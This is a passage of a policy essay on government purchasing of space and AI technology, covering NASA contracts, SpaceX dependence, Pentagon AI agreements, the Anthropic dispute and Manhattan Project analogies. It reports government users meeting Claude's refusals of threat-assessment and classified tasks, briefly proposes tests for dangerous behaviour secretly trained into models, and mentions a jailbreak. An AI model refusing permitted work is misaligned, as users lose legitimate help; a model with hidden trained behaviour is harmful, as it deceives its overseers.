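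- NASA hired two companies to develop spacesuits for the Moon at a fixed price. One pulled out when its costs outgrew the contract, which left a single supplier for something astronauts can't do without.
- NASA pays small companies an average of less than $130 million each to land scientific instruments on the Moon. The article counted one success, two partial failures, one outright failure and two cancellations.
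- Sierra Space has cut back its planned cargo flights to the station because of problems in development.

The lunar landers look less bad given their price. Four missions at less than $130 million each cost about as much as one of NASA's low-cost planetary probes, which are capped at $500 million. A buyer who expects some landers to fail could reasonably make that trade, but accepting failures would be a bad way to buy spacesuits.

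Boeing has also lost money on a fixed-price contract outside the space industry, for the new Air Force One. It recorded another $280 million loss on it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Boeing Takes $280 Million Charge On Air Force One In Second Quarter*. The first aircraft is due in 2028.

The Space Review's article argues that fixed prices work well for buying more of a known product but can be as troublesome as cost-plus for a new one, because nobody can forecast the cost of something they haven't built. Kim and Mangiuca, whose study was funded by the commercial space industry's trade association, similarly recommend fixed prices where the requirements are clear and stable. They note that agencies have generally used cost-plus where the technology is risky, the requirements are uncertain and private demand is limited. They also found that studies of public-private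 partnerships in other sectors, such as transport and health, give mixed results.

The cargo programme met these conditions fairly well. Capsules had been flying since the 1960s, and NASA had decades of experience to share. SpaceX could sell the same rocket to satellite companies, so it had a reason to invest its own money and a way to earn it back. NASA also had other bidders when one company failed. The lunar spacesuit, by contrast, had hardly any customers besides NASA. Starliner is harder to explain by these conditions, since Boeing had the same technology and potential customers available as SpaceX and still failed. The conditions make success more likely, but a project still needs a competent supplier and a buyer who can recognise an incompetent one.

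The article's remedy is a hybrid contract, in which the government would pay a fixed price plus perhaps half of any overrun. In the capsule example, it would pay $26 million of the $52 million loss. Federal rules already allow something similar, the fixed-price incentive contract. Sharing losses would make suppliers less likely to walk away, but the government would have to audit their costs again, and one attraction of milestones was avoiding those audits.

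### What a government would buy from AI companies

Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise $500 million in 2007, but the leading AI companies have little trouble attracting investors. If a government offered milestone payments for a more capable general-purpose model, it would be paying for work that investors already fund. If it only wants to use a good model, it can buy one like any other customer.

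Milestone payments are better suited to things that protect or help people who aren't the AI companies' customers, since the market pays too little for those. They would work only if someone can write a test of success in advance.

| What the government might buy | A result it could pay for | Other likely buyers | Contract that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of models | Government hackers fail to steal a dummy model within an agreed time | Developers, banks, cloud companies | Fixed price, with repeated tests |
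| Methods of evaluating models | A team finds dangerous behaviour that another team has secretly trained into a model | Mostly the developers, who have a stake in the answer | Fixed price, with several competing teams |
| Basic safety research | Nobody can specify one yet | Few | Grants or cost-plus |
| Public-interest uses, such as handling benefit claims | Fewer errors and shorter waits than under the old system | Other governments | Fixed price |

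Security looks like the best fit for paying for results. The result is fairly easy to check, and companies outside AI would want the same tools. Because attackers improve, the test would have to be repeated, so the government should pay for continued protection instead of a single demonstration.

Evaluation is the most valuable thing for a government to buy, because licensing and insurance for AI both lack proven ways to measure danger. Hiding a flaw in an AI system and paying whoever finds it would at least show which methods work on known flaws. It wouldn't prove that they work on flaws nobody planted, which may be harder to find. The government should also avoid relying on a single evaluator, even a good one, because it might then protect that firm as NASA protected Boeing.

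Paying by milestone would harm basic safety research. Researchers would choose problems with measurable results, which might not include the important question of why a model behaves as it does. For this research, the government should pay for the effort and accept that some of it will lead nowhere.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies were to build prototypes using frontier AI in military operations and administration. The Pentagon described OpenAI's as a fixed-amount agreement under "other transaction" authority, the same family of legal exceptions that NASA used for cargo. It committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start.

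On paper, the AI agreements resemble the cargo programme, with fixed sums, four competing suppliers and plenty of other customers. The totals are also similar, at up to $800 million for the AI agreements and roughly $788 million for NASA's investment. But NASA's money made a large difference to SpaceX, which says it would have been "limping along" without it. The AI agreements are small compared with the billions it costs to compete at the frontier, so the companies don't need the money enough for it to influence how they build their models.

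The agreements were also for uses of AI. They might produce better tools for the Pentagon, but they weren't meant to buy the security research or evaluation methods that private customers neglect. The Pentagon published few details of the results it would pay for, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the milestones were demanding.

The conditions a government sets may matter more than the money it pays. NASA never required the cargo companies to fly to the space station, but those that wanted its business accepted hundreds of safety and interface rules. A government could similarly refuse to run any model on its own networks unless the developer had let independent evaluators test it, protected it to an agreed standard and promised to report incidents. This would require no new licensing law, and a company could always decline.

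Because companies can decline government contracts, the conditions in those contracts have limited reach. A company with a billion private users could give up its government sales and carry on. The conditions might also apply only to the version that officials use, while the public gets another. A government can also use its contracts to impose political requirements as well as security tests. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality".

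### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

Operation Warp Speed was the American government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It backed several vaccines that worked in different ways, paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, and promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for doses only if regulators cleared the vaccine and the company delivered it. The first vaccines were ready within a year.

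Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, wants something similar for AI. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), he proposed that the government set the goal, the definitions and the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from foreign spies. He wanted an AI system that could do ten years' worth of AI research in one year, and he was certain that, with the right coordination, building it would take a year.

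Laye based part of his case on a forecasting workshop of six professional forecasters and five policy experts, run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. By his account, they doubted that the government could run AI development directly, because the talent is concentrated in a few companies. They saw a role for it in security, where Silicon Valley has little experience defending itself against foreign intelligence services. Laye's proposal for a government role in security holds up well.

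The goal he chose is a much weaker fit. Like Rocketplane Kistler, the drug companies risked spending heavily on a product that would fail, or that nobody would need by the time it was ready. Warp Speed worked partly because the government took over much of that risk. AI companies already have every reason to automate their own research. By late 2026 they were doing it without a federal programme, and Amodei was asking for a legal speed limit on it. Public money would have encouraged them to go faster.

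Warp Speed also had a test of success that people trusted. A vaccine had to protect volunteers in large trials, and an independent regulator examined the results before anyone could sell it. No comparable trial exists for an AI researcher ten times faster than a human team, and no trial could show in advance that switching it on was safe.

Paying for results would suit defences better. A government could promise to buy, at a stated price, a system that stops trained attackers from stealing a model, or a test that reliably finds hidden dangerous behaviour. If several companies tried and one succeeded, it would have a guaranteed buyer. If none succeeded, the government would owe nothing and would have learned that the problem was harder than the companies had claimed.

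## When the state depends on its supplier

NASA's cargo programme helped turn SpaceX into a company that the American government would struggle to replace. How much the government depends on SpaceX varies with the measure used.

| Measure | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|
| Licensed American launches, fiscal year 2025 | 161 of 195, or 83 percent |
| Mass that American rockets put into orbit, 2025 | 94 percent |
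| NASA's regular crew flights to the space station on commercial spacecraft, 2020 to September 2026 | All 12 |
| The most demanding national-security launches, which the Space Force shared out in April 2025 | 28 of 54, or 52 percent |

The figure for mass comes from *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. The figure overstates the government's dependence on SpaceX, because 72 percent of the company's launches in 2025 carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink. But SpaceX still made about 45 launches for other customers, more than the 34 licensed launches by the other five American companies combined.

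The national-security share is lower because the Space Force deliberately divided the launches among several companies. It gave 19 launches to United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and seven to Blue Origin. ULA plans to use Vulcan, the rocket that failed in November, so some of its launches may go to SpaceX. The Space Force has already moved GPS satellites from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9 because Vulcan was running late.

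### Why launch favours one winner

For half a century, companies threw rockets away after one flight. Recovering the booster, the large first stage, saves money on each launch but is expensive to develop. If development costs $1 billion and each reuse saves $20 million, the company breaks even after 50 flights. That would take five years at ten launches a year, but less than four months at 160.

Few companies had enough customers to fly often because launches were expensive, and launches stayed expensive because nobody flew often. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that SpaceX solved this problem by becoming its own customer. It landed its first booster in December 2015 and then built Starlink, which needs thousands of satellites and hundreds of launches. Starlink made a profit of about $4.4 billion in 2025, which can pay for further rocket development. SpaceX's engineers also learn from each flight,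 so rivals with fewer flights learn more slowly.

Starlink adds another barrier for latecomers. By July 2026 it had more than 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 working satellites in low orbit, according to Phenomenal World. Latecomers need orbits and radio frequencies too, and the best ones are being taken.

SpaceX could still lose its lead. It carried less than 10 percent of the world's mass to orbit in 2014 and close to 80 percent in 2025, so leadership can change hands within about a decade. Marcuzzi and Terzi reply that SpaceX is around ten years ahead. Their estimate is roughly right, since Blue Origin first landed an orbital booster in November 2025, about a decade after SpaceX did. A ten-year lead is long enough for a government to arrange its space programme around one company.

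### Dragon and Starlink

In June 2025 Musk, who had spent months cutting federal spending for President Trump, attacked the President's tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, which had won more than $38 billion worth over the years. Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the space station. Boeing's Starliner had returned without its crew nine months earlier, so losing Dragon would have forced NASA to rely on Russia again.

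Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and Trump didn't cancel the contracts. The next month, xAI signed its Pentagon agreement (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Each threat would also have hurt the side making it. SpaceX would have lost a major customer and probably faced a lawsuit, and NASA would have lost its only working American crew vehicle. The quarrel shows how few options NASA would have had if SpaceX had grounded Dragon, though not that SpaceX would have done it.

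Starlink gave Musk a different sort of power. Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on it after Russia's invasion in 2022. That autumn Musk threatened to stop supporting the service there, then changed his mind. Brookings' *The promise and perils of the new space boom* cited the episode as evidence of the leverage such companies have over states. Musk later disclosed that he had also refused an emergency request to extend Starlink's coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Refusing may have been wise, but it meant that a company's owner decided where an army could fight. In 2023 the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the American government contractual rights where it had depended on Musk's goodwill.

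SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so a future quarrel could involve rockets, military communications and AI models at once. Musk also advises the government on what technology it needs. He helps lead Project Meridian, a study of future military capabilities that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned in September. Three watchdog groups sued, saying the project broke the law on open advisory committees. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records. The nonprofit running the study says taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts.

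### The chartered companies

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the chartered companies, to which European states granted trading monopolies and some powers of government. England's East India Company, first chartered in 1600, could make treaties, govern territory and wage war. They think governments repeatedly made the same mistake. Each needed its company to compete with rival states, so it was lenient until a crisis forced it to act, and by then reform was slow and expensive.

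The evidence from the East India Company is good. In 1693 Parliament found that the company had been bribing politicians, but a proposal to put it under government control failed in a House of Commons where nearly a quarter of members owned its stock. In the 1770s and early 1780s, leading figures thought its collapse would ruin the British Empire. Parliament put a government-appointed governor-general over the company's Indian territories in 1773, ended its Indian trade monopoly only in 1813, and took over its territories in 1858. The Dutch East India Company was effectively bankrupt when the state nationalised it in 1795.

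The comparison with SpaceX is weaker in two ways. Space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, as Marcuzzi and Terzi concede, though they think companies gain power by the same means anyway. SpaceX is also closer to its government. A letter from London took months to get to Calcutta, whereas SpaceX's factories, launch pads and bank accounts are within reach of American courts. Although no international body can settle commercial disputes in space, which Marcuzzi and Terzi call a legal vacuum, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for authorising and supervising its own companies there. Washington therefore has authority over SpaceX if it chooses to use it.

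Marcuzzi and Terzi predict that the state will choose not to restrain SpaceX, because doing so could slow the United States in its race with China. The evidence is mixed. In 2021, after persistent lobbying, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, let SpaceX lower the orbits of about 2,800 Starlink satellites. But the FAA has proposed fines against SpaceX and required dozens of corrective actions after accidents. NASA is also paying heavily to keep Boeing's Starliner program going so that it can avoid depending on SpaceX.

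The authors suggest their argument may also apply to AI. If it does, a government racing China shouldn't attack one of its own leading AI companies, as the American government did in February 2026.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's rules for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

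The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' reasons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it was the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander in battle can't wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more general argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepted that a company may decline the government's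 business, but objected to a company taking on mission-critical work while keeping control over lawful uses.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

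The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Pentagon used Claude in the war. In October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Claude, more than a month after its own deadline. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC report as republished by MyJoyOnline, quoted sources who said that Claude had still been in use the previous week. Claude was built into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which is run by the software company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that "these things are not just plug and play".

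Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a more positive account, saying the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, since Palantir sells Maven.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged his actions in separate courts. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

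| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | A 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling on the law | Anthropic isn't a supply-chain risk | Training Claude to refuse tasks can be manipulation, whatever the motive |
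| Ruling on free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical effect | Blocks the wider ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but a contractor can still use it for unrelated business.

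The judges also weighed the facts differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so Claude itself wasn't enforcing them. The Pentagon also tests every new model before using it. Lin thought officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a deal.

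The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more concerned with what happens before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and government users had run into refusals more than once. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. At least some had an innocent explanation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more refusals in wartime. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

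Her objection matters for the whole industry, because AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, if a model refuses a lawful request for safety reasons, that refusal could help make its developer a supply-chain risk. The law limits this power by requiring an agency to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted the Pentagon's finding and excused its failure to hear Anthropic's side first as a harmless error.

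Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach almost any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

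### Who has power over whom

Marcuzzi and Terzi's prediction needs amending. Governments seem to go easy on leading companies they can't replace, and the Pentagon could replace Anthropic because it already had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. NASA had no substitute for Dragon in June 2025, and Trump did not carry out his threat against SpaceX.

Even so, replacing Claude took about seven months, during a war. Meanwhile, news reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the White House was discussing further cooperation with the company. In the short run, the government needed Anthropic more than its public statements suggested.

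The government's strongest leverage over Anthropic was its influence over the company's other customers. Losing a $200 million agreement matters little to a company of Anthropic's size. Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic was much more dangerous, because so many large companies sell to the military. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court found that no law authorised the order. If a higher court disagreed, a government could threaten any supplier's private business to get the contract terms it wanted, including terms that weakened safety rules as easily as ones that strengthened them.

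Anthropic's power was smaller than its critics claimed. It could refuse to take part in autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from asking a competitor. Musk had much more control over Ukraine's use of Starlink, because no other company offered a comparable service.

OpenAI's position makes the quarrel harder to interpret. The company says its own Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had refused from Anthropic, or OpenAI's limits are weaker than they sound. Amodei took the second view in a leaked internal memo, calling them "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell which is true without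 seeing how the contracts work in practice.

### Which remedies carry over from launch

A second supplier is the obvious protection, and it is much cheaper to have one in AI than in spaceflight. NASA has to pay Boeing to remain an alternative to SpaceX, while private customers and investors already support several frontier AI companies. However, a government should also check whether different products have the same owner. If SpaceX cut off a customer in a dispute, xAI's models might become unavailable along with Dragon and Starlink.

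A second supplier helps only if the customer can switch to it. Dragon and Starliner fit the same docking ports on the space station, which is partly why Wilmore and Williams could come home in a different spacecraft. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. Connecting a new model is easier than establishing that it can be trusted, because models answer the same question differently and analysts need to test a replacement on their own work. The Pentagon could require contractors to keep a second model tested and ready, which would cost money every year but make a seven-month scramble less likely.

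Continuty terms, which oblige a supplier to keep working for a time after a dispute, suit AI better than rockets. Dragon can't fly without SpaceX's engineers, but a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's computers keeps working whether or not Anthropic approves. A contract could therefore let the government keep using it for a fixed period under the old conditions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with such a transition. But AI models become outdated quickly, and a customer stuck with last year's version may soon be at a disadvantage, so an AI supplier's main power is that it can withhold its next model.

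Antitrust law is poorly suited to SpaceX's dominance in launch. American law generally allows a company to win a market by charging less. Forcing SpaceX to sell Starlink could take away the steady demand that makes reusing rockets profitable, and raise the price of every launch, including the government's. Regulators could more usefully watch how SpaceX treats satellite companies that compete with Starlink but need its rockets. In AI, where several strong companies still compete, antitrust enforcement could do more, by blocking mergers that reduce their number.

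Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that a government in a race will weaken its own champion, so they favour remedies that reduce its dependence on that company. Besides a second supplier and stricter purchasing conditions, they suggest putting a government representative on the boards of critical companies or buying a small stake in them, as the US government did with the chipmaker Intel. I would hesitate to apply either of the last two ideas to AI.

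 A government with a seat on Anthropic's board in February 2026 would probably have used it to remove the two restrictions.

The restrictions mattered so much because they substituted for legislation. "All lawful uses" is only as reassuring as the law itself, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. OpenAI says it would support legislation on the highest-risk military uses. If Congress set limits on when software may choose targets or search Americans' data in bulk, those limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

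## What a Manhattan Project for AI would be

A government that doesn't want to depend on a supplier can build the technology itself, and American officials have talked about doing this with AI for two years. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives examples. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to advanced AI first. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed over all the others, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials.

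People now use "Manhattan Project" for almost anything large and urgent. A stricter definition starts from six features of the original. An effort with only one or two of them might be worthwhile, but it would be an ordinary research programme.

| Feature | The atomic bomb, 1942–46 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One sponsor | The US government paid for the work and the Army directed it | Several rival companies, funded by investors and customers |
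| One defined goal | A working bomb | Many uses and no agreed finish |
| Secrecy | Most workers knew only their own task | Companies guard their newest methods, but much of the field is public |
| Priority on scarce resources | The highest wartime rating for materials | Companies bid against one another for chips and electricity |
| Control of key people and materials | The Army vetted staff and bought up uranium ore | Researchers change employers freely; the government limits exports of some chips |
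| The state as sole user | Only the US military received the bombs | More than a billion people use the products |

Some of these features depend mostly on how much power a government is willing to use, and the wartime government used a great deal. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project about 14,700 tons of silver to wind the magnets at Y-12. A modern government with emergency powers could send chips and electricity to one favoured project and vet its staff. The goal, the spread of knowledge and the existing customers would be harder to change by order.

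### A goal with no finish line

The physics of the bomb gave the project a clear threshold. If the neutrons from each split uranium atom cause fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. If they cause two, the number of splits doubles each time and reaches about 10^24 after 80 doublings, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. This takes about a millionth of a second. The engineers had to collect enough material and squeeze or push it together fast enough to cross that threshold. In July 1945 a single test in the desert showed that they had.

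A Manhattan Project for AI would have no agreed finish line. One possible goal is a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, but people disagree about which work counts and how well the system must do it. Models can also beat specialists at one task while failing at an easier one. A programme director would eventually have to declare success, and a rival could reasonably dispute it.

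The nearest thing to a threshold would be the point at which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that each round of improvement speeds up the next, much like a chain reaction. But nobody knows exactly where that point lies, and companies are already approaching it gradually as they automate more of their research. A programme could adopt it as a goal, but unlike a bomb, which does nothing until somebody sets it off, the process would have to be controlled once it was under way.

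Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, made a related objection in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They think it is dangerous to imagine advanced AI as a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest merely by existing. They expect it to be more like electricity, with the most benefit going to the country that uses it across its whole economy. Their argument is persuasive about growth and everyday military work, but less so about hacking, where a model that finds unknown flaws in an enemy's networks could matter a great deal before the wider economy has changed much. The managers of a programme with that narrower aim could at least measure its results.

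### Knowledge, money and customers

In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission that might help Germany, and the Army later divided the work so that few people could see all of it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, notes that some American policymakers expected to keep their nuclear monopoly indefinitely. Despite the secrecy, spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, which it tested in 1949.

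An AI programme would have far less to hide than the Manhattan Project did. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Chessen and Martell regard the spread of the technology since then as irreversible. Companies in several countries can train strong models, and some give theirs away. Secrecy could still protect the newest training methods and the numbers that make up the best models, which companies already try to keep from one another. That might preserve a lead of months, but it couldn't make the whole field secret.

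The money now also comes from private companies. The government spent $27 billion, in 2023 dollars, on the Manhattan Project over several years. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta told their investors to expect a combined $490 billion to $520 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. After adjusting for inflation, the planned spending is more than 16 times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project.

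Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon, each took about 0.4 percent of American output a year, or $100 billion today. For the bomb, that fits the peak years better than the average. A government spending $100 billion a year on AI would be one of several large investors, whereas in 1942 whether anyone built the factories depended on federal money. The government's particular advantages now are things money can't easily buy, such as intelligence about foreign spies, access to classified data, and the legal power to order other people to stop.

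General Groves never had to deal with customers, because DuPont had no civilian trade in plutonium to protect. If the government absorbed the leading AI companies, it would have to keep selling their products to the public or switch off services that businesses and hospitals rely on. If it kept selling them, it wouldn't be the sole user and would have to run a large consumer business beside a secret laboratory. If it stopped, customers would look for foreign substitutes, and the programme would lose the revenue that now helps pay for the research. The most workable division seems to be for the government to take only the most advanced work and leave the older products with the companies, but somebody would have to redraw the line each time the technology advanced.

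### What the comparison gets right

Gibbons is critical of the nuclear analogy, but she thinks it identifies a real problem, which is that a very few people make decisions that could harm millions. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release models that criminals or hostile states might use for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. In both cases, members of the public and national leaders have objected to leaving such decisions to one person.

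She also notes that a nuclear launch does its damage directly, while a released model does harm through other people who misuse it later. The analogy therefore describes the problem better than it supports a Manhattan Project. A centralised state programme would move the decision from several chief executives to a government led by the person who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

The comparison also holds for industrial scale. Most of the money spent on the bomb went to factories, and frontier AI likewise depends on data centers full of expensive equipment, made from chips that very few factories can produce. Because data centers and chips are physical, a government can count and control them.

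Vermeer makes this the main test of whether nuclear governance would suit AI. He compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that governments manage physical things much more successfully than knowledge. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens could have built them, but only ten have, partly because of international controls on fissile material. One of the ten, South Africa, gave its weapons up.

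According to Vermeer, a nuclear-style system might suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training a frontier model fits this description quite well. Using a finished model doesn't, because running a copy costs a tiny fraction of what training did, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it for almost nothing, which is impossible with plutonium. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking at genetic engineering instead, so a country might sensibly govern data centres and the AI models they produce in different ways.

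### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell accept that the United States may want an enormous national AI programme, but they would model it on Apollo, which they describe as public, civilian and useful to many industries. They describe the Manhattan Project as secret, military and directed at a single use. Their main argument is that a secret military project could damage public trust in useful AI. They compare this to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet which the public came to fear partly because of its association with the bomb.

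They also argue that a race based on scale suits China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. They concede that American export controls on chips help, but say China has ways to work around them.

Their programme would have a long list of jobs:

- teaching people to use AI, with advisers for small businesses modelled on the government's agricultural extension offices
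- building public applications in education, health care, government services and cyber defence
- paying for research into designs that companies neglect, in case the current approach stalls
- researching safety, and protecting models against theft
- collecting national data, including records of how experts solve difficult problems
- expanding electricity generation, especially nuclear power
- conducting diplomacy with China to keep competition from becoming a military race

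Most of these are sensible things for a government to fund, particularly the research that private customers neglect. But the list has little in common with Apollo, which had an even clearer goal than the Manhattan Project. In 1961 Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the decade, and NASA could organise its work around that goal. Improving schools and hospitals has no comparable end point. Chessen and Martell's proposal is closer to an industrial policy, which is a respectable idea but much harder to keep Congress interested in.

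They also credit Apollo with helping to start the commercial launch industry. But astronauts last walked on the Moon in 1972, and private launch companies got going only after the government stopped selling rides on the Shuttle in 1986. If Apollo is the model, its supporters need to plan for when the state stops being the main producer.

Openness also carries risks. NASA could show schoolchildren its rockets without giving anyone the means to build one, but publishing a powerful AI model gives others the technology itself. An Apollo-style programme would still need a closed part for work on dangerous capabilities, and the larger that part grew, the more the programme would resemble the secret project its proponents want to avoid.

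### Degrees of state control

A government has many options between leaving AI companies alone and taking them over, and the American government has already tried or threatened several of them.

| Degree of control | What the government can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Test a model before release if the developer agrees | The executive order of June 2026 |
| Limits on access | Decide who may use a model | Restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, also June 2026 |
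| Compulsory supply | Make a company fill government orders | The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Soft nationalisation | Direct a private company's main decisions without owning it | Federal control of the railways, 1917–20 |
| Full nationalisation | Own the assets and employ or hire the people who run them | The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |

**Voluntary review.** On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order published by the White House. It concerns hacking more than AI in general. It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing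 it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order explicitly rules out using this process to impose a compulsory licence for new models.

Even that took some bargaining. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event in May that several companies had planned to send executives to, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead. He signed the shorter version without a ceremony.

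**Limits on access.** The government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in the same month as its dispute with the company over the Fable 5 jailbreak. Such controls leave research decisions to the company but limit its freedom to sell. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so a strict rule about who may handle a model could also determine who may work on it, a power the Army held during the Manhattan Project.

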